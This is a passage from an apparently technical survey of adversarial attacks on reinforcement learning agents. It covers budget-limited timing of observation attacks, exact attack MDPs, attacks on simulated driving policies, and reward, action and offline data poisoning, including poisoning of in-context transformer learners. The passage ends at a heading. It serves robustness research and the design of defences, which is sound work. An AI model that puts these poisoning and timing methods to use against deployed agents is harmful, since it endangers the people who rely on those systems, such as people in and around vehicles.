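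In the car-racing simulator TORCS, the danger score was the car's distance from the middle of the road. The attacker tried 200 steering angles for a single step and looked three steps ahead. Attacking one step was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control, whereas Lin and colleagues' rule needed about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode. Their rule attacked on straight stretches, where the agent earns most of its reward and strongly favours continuing as before, but where a brief mistake does little harm. The critical point attacker struck near corners. It needed two steps on both Pong and Breakout, while Lin and colleagues' rule needed six and five respectively.

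Sun and colleagues also trained an attacker, the antagonist, that needs no danger score. Its neural network takes the state as input and outputs a number p and an action to force on the victim. The antagonist attacks if p exceeds 0.5 and it has made fewer than N attacks. It learns from the victim's reward with the sign reversed. It needed three attacks on each of the two Atari games. On simulated robots, it needed one for Hopper, two for an inverted pendulum, three for Walker2d and five for HalfCheetah.

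These counts depend on the assumption that the attacker can always trigger the action it wants, so they describe an attacker with a tight limit on the number of attacks and hardly any limit on their size. The antagonist also cannot plan around its remaining budget, because its network never receives the attack count. A counter outside the network blocks further attacks after the Nth, but the network's output in a given state is the same whether five attacks remain or one.

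### Dividing the size of an attack across time

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, limited the total size of the perturbations instead of their number. Their attacks alter the actions of victims with continuous controls, such as engine thrust. The attacker has a budget B for a window of H steps. A myopic attacker spends B/H at every step. A look-ahead attacker simulates the next H steps in a copy of the environment, computes the most harmful change to the action at each step, and then shrinks the whole sequence of changes to fit the budget.

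One way to shrink the planned changes to fit the budget is to subtract the same amount from each and set any that fall below zero to zero. With a budget of 2, changes of size 3, 1 and 0.5 become 2, 0 and 0, so the whole budget goes to the step where it seems most useful. The attacker carries out the first change, subtracts its size from the budget and plans again for the rest of the window.

On Lunar Lander, with a budget of 3 over five steps, splitting the budget equally had little effect, while the attacker that looked ahead lowered the score. In one episode it made the craft take off again after landing and hover until the end, burning fuel. The two attacks differed less at larger budgets, when both did a lot of damage.

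This method still falls short of the best attack. The simulated steps follow the victim's own actions, so the attacker rates each change as if it had made none of the others. It would not discover that a lie on the track makes a lie on the ledge possible. The budget also renews at the end of every window, so it limits the rate of attack, but the total can grow without limit as the episode gets longer.

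### The exact solution

According to McMahan and colleagues, early work often aimed to do damage with few attacks, while later work aimed to do as much damage as possible, regardless of the number of attacks. The attack MDP that came out of the later work can also handle a limit on the number of attacks if the state includes k, the number the attacker has left.

Let V_k(s) be the victim's return from state s when the attacker has k perturbations left and uses them as well as possible. Let Q_k(s, a) be the return from taking action a in s when the attacker has k perturbations left afterwards:

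Q_k(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′)

For a victim with a deterministic policy, the attacker compares two options:

- Waiting gives Q_k(s, π(s)), because the victim takes its own action and the attacker keeps all k perturbations.
- Attacking gives the minimum of Q_{k−1}(s, π(ŝ)) over the false readings ŝ in B(s), because the attacker has one perturbation fewer from then on.

V_k(s) is the smaller of the two. If the victim's policy is random, each option becomes an average over its actions.

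The attacker can compute this one layer at a time. V₀ is the victim's ordinary value, since no attacks are left. V₀ determines the result of attacking in each state with one perturbation left, so the attacker only has to work out when to use it. That gives V₁, which is used to compute V₂ in the same way, and so on. A budget of Γ attacks requires Γ + 1 layers.

The comparison also yields a rule for timing. Let a be the victim's own action and a′ the action that the best false reading triggers. Attacking is better when Q_{k−1}(s, a′) is less than Q_k(s, a). Subtracting both from Q_{k−1}(s, a) turns this into

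Q_{k−1}(s, a) − Q_{k−1}(s, a′) > Q_{k−1}(s, a) − Q_k(s, a)

On the right, the two immediate rewards cancel and leave

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V_{k−1}(s′) − V_k(s′)]

The left side is the extra damage from triggering a′ now, if the attacker has k − 1 attacks afterwards in either case. The right side is the value of saving an attack, which is the extra damage the attacker could do later with k attacks instead of k − 1. The attacker should strike when the left side exceeds the right. Lin and colleagues' β and Sun and colleagues' Δ are fixed thresholds, but the exact threshold varies with the state and k.

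*Learning to Attack* (2026) uses a threshold that varies in this way for contextual bandits, which are simpler decision problems in which an action does not affect the next situation. The attacker skips any situation worth less to it than a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. Suppose the attacker has one attack left and the damage available at each step is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At the last step, it should attack whatever the damage. With one more step to come, it should attack only if the damage exceeds 0.5, the average available at the last step. With two more steps to come, the threshold is 0.625.

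To measure the gain from such planning, an experiment must compare attackers that have the same information. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), which studies jamming the signals of control systems, compares a learned attacker with a greedy one that observes the same state but applies a one-step rule. It also compares the learned attacker with one that jams on a fixed schedule.

### The robot with one, two or three attacks

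On the ledge, a single lie makes the robot fall, so V_k(ledge) is 0 whenever k is at least 1. On the track, the values are as follows.

| Attacks left, k | Robot's return from the track | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 or more | 1.2 | 8.8 |

With one attack, the attacker can send the robot onto the ledge, but the robot then reads its sensor correctly and turns back. The attacker should still use the attack immediately, because the extra damage now is 10 − 9.3 = 0.7, while the saved attack would be worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 at the next step. With two attacks, the extra damage from using the first now is 8.17, while the saved attack would be worth 7.29, so the attacker should again use it immediately.

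The first attack lowers the robot's return by 0.7, and the second lowers it by another 8.1. A developer who tested the robot only against single false readings would find that it keeps 93% of its return and might conclude that it is safe.

On the track, waiting only postpones the damage. The choice is less simple if the robot starts at the gate from the earlier example, where turning keeps it in place. Falling off the ledge now gives a reward of 0 instead of −5. The table shows the robot's return from the gate.

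| Attacks left | Attacker waits | Attacker shows "ledge" | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 9.3 = 8.37 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | attack |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | wait |
| 3 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 | 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.97 | attack |

With one attack, the attacker cannot complete the lure, so it does the most harm by delaying the robot at the gate for a step. With two, it needs both for the lure. With three, it has one to spare and uses it at the gate. The best choice changes twice across the three rows, even though the state is the same. An attacker like the antagonist, which doesn't know how many attacks it has left, cannot follow this plan. If it starts with three attacks and always strikes at the gate, it uses them all there and the robot keeps 6.56. If it never strikes at the gate, the robot keeps 1.08, which is close to the best result the attacker can get with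 three attacks.

### Expected budgets and the price of an attack

Under a hard budget of one attack per run, the attacker can do 0.7 damage to the robot on the track. Under an expected budget of one attack per run, it can flip a coin before each run, attacking twice on heads and not at all on tails. Two attacks in a run do 8.8 damage, so the expected damage is 4.4. No other strategy with the same average does better, because the damage per attack is 0.7 with one attack in a run, 4.4 with two, and less than 4.4 with three or more.

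| Budget per run | Damage under a hard budget | Damage under an expected budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The general framework for expected budgets is the constrained MDP, in which the planner maximises one expected total while keeping another below a limit. A common way to solve it is to charge a price λ for each attack, called a Lagrange multiplier. The attacker then maximises

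damage − λ × number of attacks

which is a problem without a budget, so it needs no counter. If the solution uses too many attacks, the attacker raises the price and solves the problem again. The price takes the place of the value of the saved attack: the attacker strikes when the extra damage is worth more than λ.

No fixed penalty λ per attack makes the attacker choose exactly one attack against the robot. One attack is better than none only if λ is below 0.7, and better than two only if 0.7 − λ exceeds 8.8 − 2λ, which requires λ to be above 8.1. The attacker makes two attacks when λ is below 4.4 and none when it is above. An engineer who trained an attacker this way and raised the penalty to get one attack per run would see the number drop from two to zero. A fixed penalty works well when each attack adds less damage than the one before. If the first attack did 5 units of damage and the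 second added 3, any penalty between 3 and 5 would produce exactly one attack.

At a price of exactly 4.4 the attacker is indifferent between two attacks and none, and the budget determines how often it should choose each. The timing of the random choice also matters. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recall the classical result that a constrained MDP with an expected budget has an optimal policy that may randomise but needs no memory of past spending. For the robot, such a policy attacks on the track with probability one half at the first step and never at later steps, and it always attacks on the ledge. If the attacker flipped a new coin at every step on the track, it would eventually start the lure in every run and would use two attacks on average.

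*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) gives a numerical example of a budget that limits the attacker's expected cost. The attacker randomly misleads the agent about which of two sets of transition probabilities applies, and each kind of deception has a different cost. The maximum damage rises with the budget until the budget reaches 0.711, then levels off at about 44% of the largest value the agent could expect without an attack.

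The right kind of budget depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker's resources must cover many runs, an expected budget is appropriate. If the operator would stop a run after the third odd reading, the limit applies to every run, so the budget should be hard.

### When a hard budget makes planning difficult

McMahan and Zhu study hard budgets, which apply at every point in a run. Their example is a car with a limited tank, which cannot use more fuel than it has, even if its average use is within the limit. Their results also apply to the attack MDP.

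A policy that ignores past spending can be arbitrarily bad under such a budget, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. If the state includes the total spent so far, some deterministic policy is always optimal. As in the problem without a budget, the attacker gains nothing by randomising. Randomising helps a lot under an expected budget, but here every perturbation the attacker might pick has to fit within the budget.

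Counting attacks takes little computation, since a limit of Γ gives the counter only Γ + 1 possible values. The problem is harder when perturbations use different amounts of the budget. Suppose a victim earns a separate reward at each of three steps, and the attacker has a budget of 10. Removing a reward of 7 uses 6 units of the budget, and removing either of two rewards of 5 uses 5 units. Removing the largest reward does the most damage per unit, but it leaves only 4 units, too few to remove another. The best attack removes the two smaller rewards, for a total damage of 10.

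This is the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. When the items have unequal weights, each added item can double the number of possible totals. McMahan and Zhu use the knapsack problem to prove that planning under such a budget is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The same problem can arise when one attacker divides a budget among several victims. A tiny change in the budget can also sharply change the most damage the attacker can do, which in the example falls from 10 to 7 when the budget is reduced from 10 to 9.99.

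McMahan and Zhu also prove that with two separate budgets, just finding a policy that stays within both can be NP-hard. Finding such a policy is easy if the attacker can always do nothing and doing nothing uses neither budget.

With a single budget, the problem is hard only when the costs have many digits. If the costs are round numbers, only a few totals are possible and the exact method is fast. Otherwise, the attacker can round every cost down to a multiple of some unit. The resulting policy does at least as much damage as the best one within the budget, and it exceeds the budget by no more than a margin the attacker chooses. In McMahan and Zhu's knapsack experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate method, allowed to exceed the budget by 10%, took about two seconds for 100 steps.

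### Limits on how fast a perturbation may change

An attacker under a per-step budget may push a reading as far as possible to the left at one step and as far as possible to the right at the next. Few physical disturbances behave like that. A wind that pushes a robot one way usually keeps pushing it the same way for a while. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore added a second limit. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker has to satisfy both

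‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

The second limit has no effect if ε̄ is 2ε or more, because two perturbations of size ε cannot differ by more than 2ε.

What the attacker may do now depends on what it did at the previous step, so the last perturbation p has to become part of the state:

V(s, p) = min over permitted p′ of Σₐ π(a | s + p′) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, p′)]

In most of their experiments, Liang and colleagues set ε̄ to about ε/5, so moving a reading from one extreme to the other takes ten steps. An attacker who wants a car to misjudge its position in a bend has to start shifting the reading on the preceding straight, even if the early shifts do no damage by themselves.

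Limiting how much the perturbation can change between steps makes a limit on the number of attacks much tighter. If the perturbation must also start from and return to zero, and can change by at most ε̄ = ε/5 per step, it needs at least nine steps to reach its full size ε and come back. With only four steps, the largest perturbations the attacker can apply are 0.2ε, 0.4ε, 0.4ε and 0.2ε.

Liang and colleagues argue that the second limit can make an attack stronger, because the attacker has fewer possibilities to search. This can happen when the attacker learns by trial and error, but the limit cannot make the best possible attack stronger, since every attack that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first one alone. In one of their tests, against a victim trained to withstand attacks, the attack was strongest at ε̄ = 0.02, and the victim's score rose as the limit was loosened. The less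 restricted attackers could have used the stronger attack but failed to find it, so tests that relied on them overstated the victim's robustness.

### Driving policies and a handful of attacks

Since 2024, much of the work on attacks limited in number has used simulated driving, where the attacker succeeds by causing a single collision. *Less is More* (2024) trained an attacker that decides when to perturb the car's observations, and in most cases more than 90% of runs ended in a collision. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) tried to make such attackers easier to train under a strict limit on the total number of attacks.

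Their attacker observes the traffic, the action the car is about to take and the number of attacks left. It decides whether to attack and which acceleration it wants the car to choose, and a gradient method then searches for a perturbation that produces that acceleration. The attacker is rewarded only for collisions it causes. With Γ = 4 and at most 30 steps per run, an untrained attacker rarely succeeds, so it has little to learn from. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to imitate successful attacks by earlier attackers. They penalized the new attacker for departing from that policy and reduced the penalty as the attacker improved.

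The table shows collision rates with Γ = 4 and ε = 0.05 for cars trained with three standard algorithms. Without an attack, the cars collided in at most 2% of runs.

| Car trained with | Left turn, no guide | Left turn, with guide | Merging, no guide | Merging, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7% | 63.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC | 72.3% | 81.2% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 39.2% | 80.5% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

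The attackers used about three of their four attacks on average. A few well-timed perturbations were enough to cause a collision in most runs, but the results probably understate what the best attacker could do. For the TD3 car turning left, the collision rate without a guide had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The best attack has one fixed collision rate, so most of these attackers must have fallen well short of it. The guide made the result worse in the same car's merging task.

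The training procedure may add to the problem. It ends a run as soon as the attacker has used its last attack, so the attacker gets no reward for a collision a few steps later. In the notation of the exact solution, training does not count damage that occurs after k reaches 0. The attacker therefore has no incentive to learn a final attack that takes time to work.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker the same information about its remaining budget and used that attacker to train a more robust driving policy. With the default traffic and perturbation size, the car collided in 3.67% of runs, a 46% reduction from earlier training methods. The attacker is rewarded only for collisions, while the car is also rewarded for speed, so the attacker's reward is no longer simply the negative of the car's.

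*STA* (Xiong and Chang, November 2026) kept the counter but changed the perturbation. The attacker replaces the current reading from one of two inputs, the camera or the car's other data, with the reading from a fixed number of steps earlier. Each reading is genuine, but the two inputs now describe different moments. At every step, the attacker decides whether to use one of its remaining attacks and, if so, which input to delay. It earns a reward if a collision follows within a set number of steps, even if not immediately.

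In the driving simulator CARLA, against a car trained with PPO, this attack caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest rival method, with 17.8% fewer attacks. It also worked on a driving policy built on a vision-language model. The attacker observes the current readings, the car's intended action and the remaining budget, but not the old reading that it would substitute. An exact planner would also need the stored readings in its state, because they determine what the car receives during an attack.

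## 2019 to 2026: attacks on agents that are still learning

The simplest attacker on a learning agent ignores how much the victim has already learned. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied an attacker who always reports the same false cost (a negative reward) for the same state and action. Their victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. When action a in state s earns r and leads to s′, the victim updates one entry:

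Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′, and α is now the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Huang and Zhu proved that the table still converges under bounded false costs if the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. It converges to the values that would be correct if the false costs were true, so the attacker only has to choose suitable false costs and wait for the table to converge. Huang and Zhu also found a region around the true costs within which no false costs can produce the attacker's target policy.

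### The victim's table becomes part of the state

An attacker who follows the victim's progress can be much faster. Suppose the track robot's table already holds the correct values, 10 for driving forward and 9.3 for turning, and its learning rate is 0.5. The robot turns once to explore. The attacker wants to raise the entry for turning to 10.1, which is 0.8 higher than the unaltered reward would make it. Only half of any added reward enters the table, so the attacker adds 1.6, and turning now has the higher value.

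An attacker who always adds 0.8, as in the earlier example of a false reward of 2, needs four turns, which move the entry to 9.7, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.05. If the robot explores on one step in ten and then picks either action at random, it turns about once in 20 steps on the track. The attacker who knows the table therefore waits about 20 such steps, and the one who always adds 0.8 waits about 80.

The best false reward depends on the table, so the attacker's state has to include it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, define the attack state as

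(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, rₜ, Qₜ)

where Qₜ is the victim's whole table. The attacker sees all of this, adds δₜ to the reward, and the victim updates its table with rₜ + δₜ. The new table depends only on the attack state and δₜ, so the attacker's problem is still an MDP, although the state must also include the time if the learning rate changes. The attacker pays 1 for every step at which the table does not yet favour the target policy, and it minimises the expected total.

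This MDP is far larger than the one for a finished policy. The robot's table has four entries, each a continuous number. Even if each were rounded to one of 100 values, there would be 100 million possible tables. The table for a ten-by-ten grid with four moves has 400 entries. Zhang, Ma and colleagues therefore trained their attacker with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. They also replaced the all-or-nothing cost with a measure of how far the table is from favouring the target policy, because a learning attacker gets little guidance from a cost that stays at 1 until it succeeds.

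An attacker who cannot see what the victim has learned has to estimate it. Telikani and Gandomi (2026) do this in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* by regularly refitting a model of the victim to its recent choices.

### How large the false rewards must be

Suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. The discounted sum of such changes is at most Δ/(1 − γ), and Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that every entry in the table eventually stays within that distance of its true value. At worst, the attacker lowers the best action's value by this amount and raises a rival's by the same amount. The order of the two cannot change if the gap between them is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ). The victim therefore ends up with the optimal policy whenever

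Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between best and second-best action) / 2

The attacker is sure to succeed above a higher threshold. To see why, let it choose a false table in which every target action is worth x more than in the true one and every rival x less. A reward equals Q minus γ times the value of the next state, so these changes require changing the rewards by at most x + γx. With x = Δ/(1 + γ), that is exactly Δ. The target action then beats its rivals if 2x exceeds the original gap, which gives

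Δ > (1 + γ) × (largest gap the attacker has to reverse) / 2

The paper's main example is a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. The attacker wants the victim to move left, into the wall, whenever it is in the leftmost state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of moving right from that state is 0.385 and the value of moving left is 0.247.

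| Example | Gap to reverse | Victim safe below | Attack certain to succeed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state chain | 0.139 | 0.0069 | 0.132 |
| Robot, taught to turn on the track | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.665 |

The upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one in both examples. This ratio is 19 here and would be 199 at γ = 0.99, so the theory leaves a wide range of Δ undecided. Against the robot, fixed false rewards work once Δ exceeds 0.184, if the attacker subtracts Δ from the reward for driving forward and adds it to the rewards for turning in both states. On the chain, trained attacks succeeded at Δ = 0.1, which is also below the upper threshold.

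As a defence based on the lower threshold, Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is better than the others by a wide margin. This helps only if the margin is wide compared with the changes the attacker can make.

### Leading the victim to the right state

On the chain, a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2, which ignores the victim's table, left the victim without the target policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. A hand-designed adaptive attack with Δ = 1 needed 30.4 steps, and the best version refined by TD3 needed 13.

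The non-adaptive attacker is slow because it must wait for the victim to reach the leftmost state by chance. The victim prefers to move right, so the expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The adaptive attacker uses false rewards to lead the victim to that state. If there are several target states, it starts with the one farthest from the victim's starting point, teaches the target action there, and then leads the victim to the next without undoing what it has taught.

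The larger Δ accounts for part of the difference between 9,430 and 30.4. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared the attacks with Δ fixed at 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. At Δ = 0.1 on the five-state chain, however, the adaptive attacks were no better than the others, because the attacker could not make changes large enough to use its knowledge of the table.

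The guarantee for the hand-designed attack also requires few target states. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, one term in the bound on the attack's cost grows twentyfold with each additional target state. Without the hand-designed attack as a starting point, TD3 did not teach all the target actions in any of four tests, so these experiments don't show how fast the best attack would be.

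### The cheapest false environment

An attacker may care more about the total amount of falsification than about speed. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, look for the smallest change to the environment that makes a target policy π† better than every alternative by a margin m. They measure a policy by ρ, its average reward per step without discounting. If the attacker changes the rewards from R to R̂, the problem is to

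minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + m for every other policy π

where ρ̂ is the average under the false rewards. The attacker can measure the change by its largest entry or by a total over all entries. With 20 states and two actions there are more than a million policies, but it is enough to compare the target with its 20 neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state.

Let π′ be the neighbour that takes action a in state s, and let μ(s) be the share of time it spends there. The attacker can make the target win by subtracting

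χ(s, a) = [ρ(π′) − ρ(π†) + m] / μ(s)

from the reward for a in s, or nothing if this is negative. The division by μ(s) is needed because the penalty lowers the neighbour's average only while the neighbour is in s. This attack always works, so the least cost is at most ‖χ‖. It is also at least κ/2 times the largest entry of χ, where κ measures how far the possible next states overlap between different states and actions. If they don't overlap at all, κ is 0 and the lower bound is useless.

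The robot earns 1 per step by driving forward and 0.6 by turning back and forth. To teach it to turn with a margin of 0.1, the attacker can subtract 0.5 from the reward for driving forward. The attacker can also halve the largest change by subtracting only 0.25 from that reward and adding 0.25 to the reward for each turn.

The smaller change to each reward adds up to a larger total when the robot learns as it goes. Suppose the robot drives forward on 50 of its first 1,000 steps and turns on the rest. An attacker who changes only the reward for driving forward falsifies 50 rewards by 0.5 each, for a total of 25. An attacker who changes both rewards falsifies all 1,000 by 0.25 each, for a total of 250, and has to continue for as long as the robot learns. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged when they attack such learners.

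They can then bound the total cost using the victim's regret, the reward it loses during learning compared with always following the best policy. An efficient learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the false environment, the target policy is best and each departure from it adds to the regret, so the number of departures is at most roughly the regret divided by m. The attacker incurs a cost only when the victim departs from the target policy, so its average cost per step falls towards zero, and its total cost is lower against a more efficient learner.

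The attacker can change the transitions instead of the rewards, but this does not always work. For example, the attacker could make the robot slip onto the ledge with probability q whenever it drives forward on the track. The average reward of driving forward then falls to 1/(1 + q), which is below 0.6 when q exceeds two thirds but never below 0.5, so this attack cannot achieve a margin above 0.1. In a four-state test by Rakhsha and colleagues, reward attacks were possible at every margin, while transition attacks were impossible at margins above 0.85. In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker can change both rewards and transitions.

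### Replacing the learner's actions

An attacker who can change only actions has less freedom, because every reward the victim receives is a genuine reward for some action. Liu and Lai measure the size of this attack by the number of actions the attacker replaces. In their white-box attack, the attacker leaves target actions alone and replaces every other action with the worst one available.

This requires an action worse than the target action, and the robot has none worse than turning. If it always turns from now on, its return from the track is 6.3. If it drives forward once first, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 6.3, or about 6.7. If the robot also had a brake, which earned 0 and kept it on the track, braking once before always turning would give a return of about 5.7. The attacker could then replace every "forward" with "brake", and the robot would learn to turn.

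Without a brake, the attacker could still swap the two commands on the track. The robot would learn to send "turn", which would drive its wheels forward, so it would earn as much as before. The attacker would have to intervene at nearly every step and would do no lasting harm.

Let R(T) be the victim's regret over T steps of training, and let g be the smallest difference in any state between the value of the target action and that of the worst action. The white-box attacker replaces at most R(T)/g actions on average. A black-box attacker has to discover the worst action by trying actions out. Liu and Lai prove that with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, its cost is at most about

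H · R(T)/g + 307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p)/g²

where p is a small permitted probability of failure. The added cost of exploration grows only with the logarithm of training time, but the constants are enormous. The test environment had ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, and training lasted for a billion episodes. The second term alone then exceeds 10 billion, the total number of steps. The measured results are more informative. The cost did grow logarithmically, and the black-box attack did nearly as well as a white-box attack that substituted the worst action equally often.

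*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous actions such as steering angles. A victim rarely chooses exactly the target angle, so the attacker accepts any action within a set distance of it. The attacker searches for the worst action by repeatedly dividing the range of actions in two. The bound on the cost of exploration grows with the number of episodes raised to a power below 1, rather than only with its logarithm as before. The paper also lists an earlier attack on m learners at once, whose cost bound grows with m³.

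### When the environment itself prevents poisoning

A tabular learner stores each action's value separately, so the attacker can penalise one action without affecting the others. Learners for large problems usually describe states and actions by a limited number of features, so changing one reward also affects the estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences for attacks in linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the features.

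Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and the reward has the form a + b × speed. If b is positive, fast is best, and if b is negative, slow is best. No choice of a and b makes medium speed strictly best, so an attacker restricted to rewards of this form cannot teach the robot to drive at medium speed. The attacker can easily teach it to drive fast by making b positive while keeping the reward for driving fast unchanged.

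The general test is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for false rewards that maximise the gap g between the target action and the next best one:

maximise g subject to Q̂(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + g

for every state s that the target policy reaches and every other action a. Q̂ is the value under the false rewards, which must be linear in the features, must stay within a size limit and must agree with the true rewards for all target actions. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. If the largest g is positive, the attacker can teach the target policy to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than training time, at a total cost that also grows more slowly. If g is zero or negative, the environment is "intrinsically robust" for that target. In the negative case, the proof shows that at least one standard learner, with no special defences, can withstand every attack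 of such limited cost.

For learners with a table, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the formula g = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which relates the gap g to Δ₃, the upper threshold of Zhang, Ma and colleagues. The earlier construction guarantees this gap, but the largest possible gap can be wider. For the robot, the formula gives a positive gap only when Δ exceeds 0.665, whereas a penalty of 0.37 on driving forward is enough to make turning look better.

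The experiments used three simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah and Pendulum. The researchers trained a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear, then applied the test. For each task, they collected 100 cases that the test rated vulnerable and 100 that it rated robust, and attacked each case for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Vulnerable: victim learned the target behaviour | Robust: victim did not learn it |
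|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcome well, but the same task could be vulnerable in one case and robust in another because the network learned different features each time. Robustness therefore depends on the features as well as the task. The result also applies to only one target policy at a time, so an attacker who only wants the robot to perform badly could pick another target, as in the example of the three speeds.

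The cost bound for the black-box version of the attack grows as T to the power 3/4, so training has to last 10,000 times longer for the bound on average cost per episode to fall by a factor of ten. If the black-box test finds no attack, the environment may still be vulnerable, since a different attack might work.

### Dividing a budget over a fixed dataset

Offline learners train on a fixed set of recorded transitions and never interact with the environment. The attacker can inspect the whole dataset in advance and decide which records to change. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, base this decision on the temporal-difference error, or TD error. For record i, it is the difference between the victim's current estimate and the value towards which the record pulls it:

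dᵢ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A record with a large TD error pulls harder on the estimate, so changing it should do more damage. If εᵢ is the size of the change to record i and C the total budget, the attacker solves

maximise Σ |dᵢ| εᵢ subject to Σ εᵢ² ≤ C

With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the solution satisfies |dᵢ| = 2λεᵢ, so each change is proportional to the record's TD error. For two records with errors of 10 and 1 and a budget of 101, the best changes have sizes 10 and 1 and give a weighted sum of 101. Two equal changes with the same budget would give a sum of only 78.

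On the simulated robot Walker2d, a victim trained on clean data with the offline method CQL scored 3,718. In the setting where the attack did the most damage, random noise lowered the score to 3,152. Changing the records with the largest TD errors by equal amounts lowered it to 929, and spreading the budget in proportion to the errors lowered it to 681. Most of the damage therefore came from choosing the right records and the right direction of change. In one of the 28 configurations, equal changes did more damage than proportional ones (a score of 859 against 924), although Qiu and colleagues write that their proportional allocation did better in every configuration.

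The allocation is optimal only for this simplified sum, which treats the records as independent and leaves out other factors in how strongly a record affects the trained network. The abstract also says the changes evade statistical defences, but the paper reports no test against a detector. The method makes its largest changes to a few records, and a search for outliers might find these large changes more easily than small ones spread over many records.

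### Learners whose weights no longer change

Some agents continue to learn after their weights are fixed. An in-context learner is a neural network that chooses each action by reading the record of its past actions and rewards, so an attacker can mislead it by falsifying rewards in that record. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) tests such attacks on a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which learns from many tasks to predict the best action in a new one.

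Their simplest task is a bandit with five options, whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can change the reward on a random 40% of the steps, by a fixed amount for each option, and is penalized if the combined size of these amounts exceeds 3. This budget is soft, but even without exceeding it, the attacker can make the best option look like the worst, because subtracting 3 from its reward on 40% of the steps lowers its average by 1.2.

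The researchers compared three defences. Two are modified versions of standard bandit methods: a robust form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, and a form of the upper-confidence-bound method that discards the highest and lowest rewards. The third is adversarial training, which trains the transformer against attackers that improve along with it. The table shows regret over 500 steps. Choosing options at random would give a regret of about 167.

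| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 |
| Upper confidence bound, extremes discarded | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 |

The modified bandit methods hardly helped, while adversarial training reduced the regret under attack by more than half. But the protection depended on the kind of attacker used in training. When the attacker was also a transformer and adapted to the interaction so far, the regret of a victim trained against fixed changes rose to 88.1. A victim trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1, but without an attack its regret was 21.3, compared with 13.8 for the victim trained against fixed changes.

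In a small grid world with two goals, the reward of natural policy gradient, an ordinary learning method, fell only from 242 to 229 under an attacker trained against it. But natural policy gradient needed 100 episodes to learn each task, while the transformer learned within a single episode.

### An attacker who follows a learning defender

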